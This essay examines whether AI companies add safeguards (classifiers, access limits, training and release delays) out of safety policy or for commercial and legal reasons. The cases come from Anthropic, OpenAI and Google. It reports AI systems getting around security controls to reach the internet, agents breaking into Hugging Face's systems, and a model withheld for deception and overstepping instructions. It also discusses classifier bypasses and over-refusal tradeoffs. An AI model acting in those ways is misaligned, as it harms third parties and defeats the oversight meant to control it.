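# Why AI Companies Add Safeguards: Customers, Reputation, Lawsuits and Abuse as Alternatives to Safety Policy

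## Safeguards and the reasons a company may have for adding them

A safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI model does, who can use it or when it is released. Many companies that build large models publish a safety framework, a policy that ties defined levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. When these companies announce a new limit, they usually cite safety as the reason. The same step can also help a company with customers, publicity, lawsuits or costs, so outsiders often disagree about why the company took it.

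In a current case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the delay alongside the company's stock-market debut eleven days earlier and a run of public criticism from safety researchers. A sceptical blogger, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, accused Anthropic of disclosing a risk to investors and then presenting it to everyone else as leadership. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reported, without endorsing it, a suspicion that calls for a slower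 pace come from a wish to slow the industry's enormous capital spending.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category, such as help with a cyberattack. It reads each request before the main model does and estimates how likely the request is to belong to that category. If the estimate passes a cutoff the company has chosen, the system refuses the request, or lets it through and marks it for a person to look at. Otherwise the main model writes its answer, and a second classifier may read that answer as it appears and cut it off partway. Companies also train the main model itself to decline certain requests. Google says it designed its Gemini 4 Argon model to refuse help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new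 AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report. A classifier adds a check that can still work after a user has found a way around the main model's training to refuse.

Much of a company's choice about a classifier is where to set the cutoff, the score at which it blocks a request. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attempts to do harm. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 over-refusals, or blocked harmless requests, to stop 95 harmful ones. A higher cutoff blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more attacks through, and a lower one does the reverse. A company worried only about attacks and a company worried only about annoyed customers could use the same classifier with very different cutoffs.

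An access restriction lets only approved or identified users reach a model or some of its abilities. Under its Fairwind programme, Google vets an organisation, opens the model to approved teams inside it, and forbids the organisation to resell or share that access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, much as Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. On 13 October, Google's chief AI architect announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*).

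Google then repeated the sequence with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. By then Fairwind had 650 partners, including the security firm CrowdStrike and the consultancy Accenture, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. On 10 November, after two weeks in a security-only preview, Carbon opened to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that costs $100 a month in the United States (The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*). The remaining paywall was not an access restriction in the sense used here, because anyone with the money could get past it.

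The remaining kind of safeguard is delay, which can happen at several points, including before training. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called that substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

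A company can delay its own use of a new model. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

The public notices when a company delays a model's general release. In September, OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what its users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions when pursuing a task (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

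Fortune's headline said Anthropic was pausing a release, while the Associated Press's headline said it was delaying training. Anthropic did both, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, though it had released new versions of its top models as recently as 9 November. Delaying training leaves no new model for anyone to misuse, but if a company delays only the release, its staff can still use the model and thieves can try to steal it. Anthropic told the news site Axios, in remarks relayed by Inc. Russia, that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe, because the risks of internal use remain.

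### Reason, justification and effect

People arguing over a safeguard can easily confuse the reason for it, the justification and the effect. The reason is what led the company to add the safeguard. The justification is what the company says led it to do so. The effect is what the safeguard does to safety and to everything else once it is in place.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed because it needed time to improve its model's alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As a result, Nolan reported, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work, and was setting up new computing systems to guard the weights. Amodei also spoke of "costly delays" in launching models.

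A possible effect on the share price is much harder to establish. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but on the same day the index provider MSCI added the company to one of its global indexes, which forces funds that track the index to buy the shares. The German investor page *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell which factor was decisive. Even if the announcement caused the whole rise, this would bear on the company's reason for the decision only if the people who made it had expected and wanted the rise.

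The reason is the hardest of the three to observe, though the timing helps a little. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The blogger argues that outsiders cannot audit either the old start date or the new one, but believes there was some delay because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk. If that account is right, the company made the decision before its shares were listed, so the jump in their price cannot have prompted it. The company could still have wanted to reassure future investors or answer critics.

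A company that sincerely cares about safety may also have commercial reasons for adding safeguards. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations also play a large part (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). One company, or even one person, can have both motives. For example, a safety team may ask for a delay because it is worried, and a finance team may agree because the delay suits the budget.

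An observer also cannot infer a company's reason for adopting a safeguard from its effects. A safeguard adopted for money can still reduce harm. A company that cared only about profit would want to protect its model weights from theft, and that protection would also keep them from criminal groups. A safeguard adopted for safety can also help the business, since withholding a model that tends to overstep its instructions spares business customers an unreliable product. Costs are somewhat more informative than benefits, because a step that loses money is hard to explain as simple profit-seeking. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But companies often spend money now in the hope of earning trust later, so a cost weakens the commercial explanation without ruling it out.

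### Explaining a safeguard by what would have happened without it

Saying that a framework explains a safeguard means that, without the framework, the company would not have added the safeguard, or would have added it in a different form or at a different time. The framework pull is the part of the decision that would have been different without the framework. Legal pull is the part that would have been different without a law.

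The framework's effect on a decision is the difference between what the company did and an estimate of what it would have done without the framework, with the same model, customers and rivals, and the same managers with the same worries. If the company delayed a model by six weeks, but would have delayed it by four anyway because its computers were busy, the framework accounts for two weeks of the delay.

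A company's reason for restricting a model is sometimes easy to identify. Arab News reports that in June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude models that the company had already released to the public. Anthropic almost certainly would not have suspended access without the order, so government pressure explains nearly all of the suspension.

Most cases are less clear, so the question should cover a safeguard's form and timing. Google limited Argon to vetted experts for 13 days. A careful software firm might run a two-week trial with chosen partners before opening any product, but a framework could still have determined that those partners would be security experts. A framework can also leave a company considerable room to decide who gets access. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model reached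 the higher of two cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's framework, which calls for strong safeguards. OpenAI still opened it to developers and all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, rather than a short list of approved users, at half the price of its predecessor and with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra.

The answer also depends on what one removes. People at a company write a framework because they worry about what its models could do. If only the document is removed, those people are still there and may delay a model anyway. In that case safety was the reason for the delay and the framework pull was zero. Anthropic's six-week delay may be an example, since Amodei presented it as a proactive step that the company chose to take. If the worry is removed as well, the question is about a different company. Removing only the document is more useful for judging frameworks, because a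 framework is something a company can adopt, copy or drop.

Influence can also pass from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this as close to Anthropic's founding idea. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in it. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes exert a similar pull. He calls these forces market-like and says people underestimate them. He relies on his own recollection, without figures, and his account reflects well on his company, but the mechanism is plausible enough. If it works as he describes, Google or OpenAI could add a safeguard partly because of Anthropic's framework and not at all because of their own.

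Asking whether a company would have added a safeguard without a particular reason can also suggest that no reason mattered. If the decision was overdetermined, the company had enough reasons that removing any single one would have changed nothing, even though together they produced the safeguard.

### Why the answer matters

A company's reason for a safeguard may hardly matter when judging a single decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate holding it back (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). On that view, the decision was good because of its effect.

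A company's reason for adding a safeguard matters to anyone who wants to give credit for it or predict the company's next decision. If business customers or courts would have produced the same limit anyway, the company's safety framework deserves less credit, and a legislator who writes that framework into law will gain less than the record of safeguards suggests. The safeguard may also disappear when the market changes. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that put the best open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A company that delays a release can lose customers and its technical lead if rivals keep shipping, as Inc. Russia notes. It might then shorten a trial period or loosen a classifier even though the danger had not changed. A company can also rewrite its own framework, but if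 the framework is published, outsiders can compare the new version with the old one.

Knowing why companies add safeguards also helps show where safeguards are likely to be missing. No customer would notice if Anthropic skipped its 14-day wait on internal research. If commercial reasons explain most of what companies do, safeguards should be weakest where buyers and journalists cannot see them.

Several people who welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had a related worry. Fazl Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked for a way to determine how companies reach such decisions and for independent oversight of them. Jackson gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not make such decisions. Their case is strongest if companies add safeguards only when it suits them. It is weaker, but still holds, if frameworks make companies take steps they would otherwise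 have skipped.

A rival explanation is any reason other than the framework or the law that could have led a company to add the same safeguard. Businesses that buy model access for their staff or products may want assurances before they sign. A company may hope to avoid a scandal, or to win praise from the press, the public and the people it wants to hire. The risk of a lawsuit, or the terms of an insurance policy, can make it cheaper to add a safeguard than to go without one. Checks on users and requests can stop fraud and other abuse that costs the company money. Limits on access also hinder distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, often a competitor's. When computing capacity is scarce, a company can ration it by letting fewer people use a model.

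## How a safety framework or a law leads to a safeguard

Most safety frameworks consist of promises that, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put specific protections in place before continuing work on that model. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Laws sometimes lead to safeguards through these frameworks and sometimes require safeguards directly.

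### From a test result to a release decision

The process starts with a test of what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on those too. Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them, in one case so that opening a file in the browser let it run commands on the computer.

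Someone at the company then compares the results with a threshold, which is usually a written description rather than a score. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's higher cybersecurity level, if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI's staff had to judge how far the result applied to "many" systems.

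Anthropic has had the same trouble with biology. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but that those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

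A framework therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required the stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI acted on a similar basis in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Under a rule like this, weak tests lead to more safeguards, though the company still decides how much doubt is enough to require them.

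The next step is to decide what protections the threshold requires. Anthropic's older policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and the deployment standard for the third level, ASL-3, required measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that this could be read as requiring protection against every path to harm, or safeguards that never fail. The company chose a looser reading, which required it to identify the most likely paths and put significant obstacles in them, partly because it judged that a stricter reading would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

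Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate and how to proceed with development or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who elect board members. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic promises a full outside review only for its most capable models, and only when it has cut so much from the public report that readers could not judge it.

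At the end, the company ships the model with its ordinary protections, ships it with restrictions, or holds it back. No regulator or independent tester has to agree at any of these steps. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in May 2025

Anthropic announced its first use of ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, according to Crouse (2025), *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not settled whether Opus 4 crossed that threshold. The model had clearly outscored its predecessor, Claude Sonnet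 3.7, on stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic activated the protections because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

Anthropic had already decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to put the stricter protections on its next, most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to spend time refining them. The test results for Opus 4 later supported this decision.

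The new protections included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic exempted some vetted users from the classifiers, paid outsiders to report ways around them, and used more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, because a thief would have to copy a very large file to steal the weights.

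There is fairly good evidence that the framework shaped the May 2025 safeguards. In October 2024, when none of its models needed ASL-3, Anthropic had already published a plan with access controls, real-time classifiers, slower offline monitoring and a rapid response to new ways around the protections. The safeguards follow that plan closely, and Anthropic matched each of its deployment measures to a criterion in the policy. It also said that it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A company that wanted the classifiers for other purposes would have little reason to say this. The announcement did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said had not approached the threshold.

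Anthropic later said that it built better classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard. The company has an interest in saying that its policy worked, but the statement fits the dates, and in the same post Anthropic admitted that other parts of the policy had failed.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have built similar classifiers without the framework. Anthropic was already worried about biological weapons when it wrote the framework. Other companies have since added classifiers for them too, but several of those companies have their own frameworks, so they are weak evidence of what happens without one. The framework probably affected the classifiers' form and timing more than whether they were built at all.

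Anthropic also kept considerable freedom over how strict to make the safeguard. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the first classifiers dealt only with biological ones. The company's main evidence that classifiers work came from a public challenge on an earlier version, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours on average. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be easier to get around than the challenge results suggested.

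### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework had its most visible effect in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on the 7th, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions wherever it ran as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

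The framework was not OpenAI's only reason to slow down. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models meant for release.

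Some of the measures can be traced to either the break-in or the framework. OpenAI restricted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet immediately after the break-in, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, so the framework cannot have been the reason for that step. In its September account, OpenAI also linked the two-week pause to the break-in. But it extended monitoring beyond training and tests to every use of Astra with tools only after the finding of 7 August. That extension is the clearest example in the episode of the framework leading to a safeguard. It also took a lot of computing power, since OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored.

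OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was, making it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI said most customers would get the model without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Those would go first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of improper requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that in such cases, tasks sent through the developer interface would halt.

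OpenAI released the model on 3 September, only 27 days after the first warning. That day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost a few weeks and one set of features because the model reached the highest level in the framework. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, although it also wanted to sell the model.

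### Whether the framework stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. The company's head of safety systems said this was because the model was more deceptive and more likely to overstep instructions. Those reasons concern the model's behavior, while Critical is a level of ability that even a well-behaved model can reach.

There are two ways to connect the decision to a written standard. In its September account, OpenAI said that a model at Critical needs protection against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users, and that this includes "a very high standard for alignment". On that reading, a model as capable as Astra that behaved worse would fail a condition of the framework. But in August, OpenAI had said that it now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach that "extends beyond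 the current Preparedness Framework". The company could therefore have held the model to newer internal standards that the framework did not yet contain.

The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because the reported reasons closely match the newer standards and do not depend on any threshold. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. The company had just called the earlier Astra its most aligned model to date, so it had an obvious reason not to replace it with a worse-behaved one, with or without a framework.

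### How companies change their own rules

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this general pledge in the February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). There it separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

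Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that politics in the United States had turned against regulation, and that no single company could provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but had decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

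Changing the promise openly was better than keeping it in name while removing its substance. But Anthropic made the change before the promise had constrained it much. It said that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Outsiders therefore never saw whether the old promise would have held back a model that Anthropic badly wanted to release.

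Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay a model. It will do so if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make that case and it cannot. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not meet either condition. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers. The framework can therefore still explain a classifier at Anthropic, but it can explain a delay only in rare circumstances.

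In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. Postponing its next model's training in November looks like a use of that freedom.

Smaller edits can matter as much as large ones. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It said that stolen weights were not the most likely route to the harms it was concerned about and that few employees could steal them. In late May 2026, less than three weeks before it had to suspend two newly launched models, it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams, while the new wording covers models that can substitute for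 scarce world-class specialists. That is harder to meet, but the new threshold also includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the February version concerned only damage far beyond it.

Neither edit proves that Anthropic changed the rule so that it could release a model. Staff are also most likely to notice a badly worded rule while preparing for a launch, and an outsider cannot tell from the dates alone which reason prompted the edits.

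OpenAI has also left itself room to change its requirements. In April 2025, it said it might "adjust" them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). In August 2026, it said it would revise its framework again, this time because the existing one did not cover enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. So two companies with broadly similar frameworks could reach different decisions in the same month, and each could say it had followed its own rules.

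### What the laws in force require

Two laws that already apply to the largest developers deal directly with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification. SB 53 therefore requires a safeguard only if the developer has committed to it in its own framework.

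The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Since August 2025, it has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These duties require safeguards, but the Act does not say that the safeguards must include a classifier or an access restriction. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which again involves writing a framework.

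Neither law sets a capability level at which a company must withhold a model, so their effect on any single release is hard to see. It is easier to see in the existence of the frameworks and in the consequences of departing from them once they are public. SB 53 may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that publishes a strict framework can more easily break the law by missing its own target than a company that publishes a vague framework.

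It therefore matters which document a company has offered as its legal one. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic keeps one framework for SB 53 and another for itself. The company describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulation. It says the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it. A footnote in the February 2026 policy also says that the company handles SB 53's definitions in separate documents.

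The compliance framework can also guide Anthropic's decisions, because it has capability tiers and describes protections, and SB 53 obliges the company to follow it. It is broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, since it covers attacks on computer systems. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, so they could not have required Anthropic to limit Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

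This arrangement means Anthropic could withdraw its general promise to pause without changing the document that California law holds it to. The company may keep the two separate because a voluntary policy can aim higher if missing a goal is not an offence. A less flattering explanation, equally consistent with the documents, is that it has kept its most demanding commitments where no one can enforce them.

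### The export order of June 2026

The US government intervened much more bluntly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's post, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had launched the models that week, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 only for partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

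The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, so it disabled both models for all customers. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) describe the same sequence.

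The government's legal power came from export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain security tasks, such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which disagreed with them.

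Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction on 30 June with a letter stating that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access the next morning (Willison, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The quick return suggests that little besides the order was keeping the model offline.

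At around the same time, OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two newest models for 18 days and might well have treated it as an order. In that case, the law would be part of the reason for OpenAI's restriction, even though no law required it.

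## Business customers who pay for trust

A business that builds an AI model into its work suffers much of the harm when the model fails. If a bank uses a model to answer questions about mortgages, the model might invent an interest rate and anger a customer, or reveal one customer's finances to another, which the bank would have to explain to a regulator. The bank's security and legal staff will therefore set conditions before they approve a contract, and the seller may add a safeguard to win the sale, even if its safety framework doesn't require one.

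Anthropic is more exposed to this pressure than a company that relies on consumer subscriptions. In June 2026 the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put enterprise customers, businesses that buy model access for their own staff or products, at 80% of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Two such customers account for about a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Customers that large can ask for changes that small ones cannot.

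An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that the more an AI agent can do on a customer's systems, the more damage it can cause, and that this could hurt Anthropic's investors through lawsuits, higher security costs, slower launches or lost trust among business customers. The analyst added that because safety is central to Anthropic's brand, the company should have more to say about these risks than almost any other AI company.

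### What large buyers ask for

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system the company had designed with more than 100 business customers. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and all of them are pleased, but the page is still a good guide to what such buyers want. One organisation said eight of its members had worked with Anthropic on the terms for running the most capable models inside a large bank. They wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

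Some of these conditions come from rules the buyers themselves must follow. Law firms handle privileged documents, banks non-public information and drug companies safety reports, all of which outsiders generally may not read. Adding a supplier that stores data also means notifying the buyer's own customers and updating contracts. Many buyers therefore wanted their records to stay with the cloud provider they already used.

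Almost all of these conditions protect the buyer. A bank loses money if its records leak or a thief uses its account. If a stranger used the same model to plan a poison attack, the bank would lose nothing in particular, so its purchasing staff have no reason to ask for a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents. They would notice one only when it blocked a harmless request. Business demand should therefore lead to good encryption and audit logs, but much less protection for people who are not customers.

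The two kinds of protection sometimes overlap. Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen enterprise logins, which are hard to detect without watching traffic for unusual behaviour. Customers have good reason to want this monitoring, and it also hinders criminals who plan to attack someone else.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say, as Anthropic does, that they will not train their models on business customers' data without permission. Because they all make this promise, it is unlikely to win any of them a contract, though a seller that dropped it would probably lose some. The companies have more room to compete over how long they keep a customer's data and who can read it. Even for its most advanced models, OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention, meaning it does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. It is also testing a system that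 would hide the data from OpenAI while its models are working on it, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's best-known statements about safety and business are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Companies have stronger legal reasons to be careful in an S-1 than in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the final registration statement contained a false statement about something important or left out something it needed to include, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. An investor who sues over a misleading blog post usually has to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it.

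Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, also review the drafts. They may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before publishing. However, the regulator does not vouch for the published prospectus, whose cover page carries the standard warning that it is a crime to claim that the regulator has approved the shares or judged the prospectus accurate.

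A company faces legal penalties for leaving out a risk but loses very little by listing one that never materialises, so long lists are normal. Anthropic's runs to 93 pages, nearly a third of the filing. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Readers learn little about how likely the company thinks a risk is from a warning that something "could" hurt the business. They learn more when the company reports an event that has happened or a decision that has cost it money.

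By that standard, Anthropic's general statements about safety are close to boilerplate. It warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that people might get around its classifiers. More specifically, it admitted that how well it verifies customers depends on the channel they buy access through. An access restriction may therefore be weaker in some sales channels than in others.

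The warning about the brand shows that Anthropic expects to lose customers if it has a safety failure. Spending more on safety would not necessarily bring in more customers, though, because a buyer can learn from the news that a supplier had a break-in but cannot easily tell whether it tested a model for two weeks or six. Past a certain point, extra spending may prevent accidents without winning any contracts, and Anthropic has to decide how much to spend without knowing what it will earn in return.

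Anthropic also wrote the S-1 for people who might buy its shares. The blogger thezvi read it closely and concluded that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the S-1 and the blog posts err in opposite directions, because a company may exaggerate its sacrifices to legislators or recruits but has reason to hide them from shareholders. A costly safeguard that appears in the S-1 is therefore more believable than one that appears only in a blog post. The best example is Anthropic's rule on keeping customer data, which, according to thezvi, the company discusses on page 49.

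### The 30-day data rule

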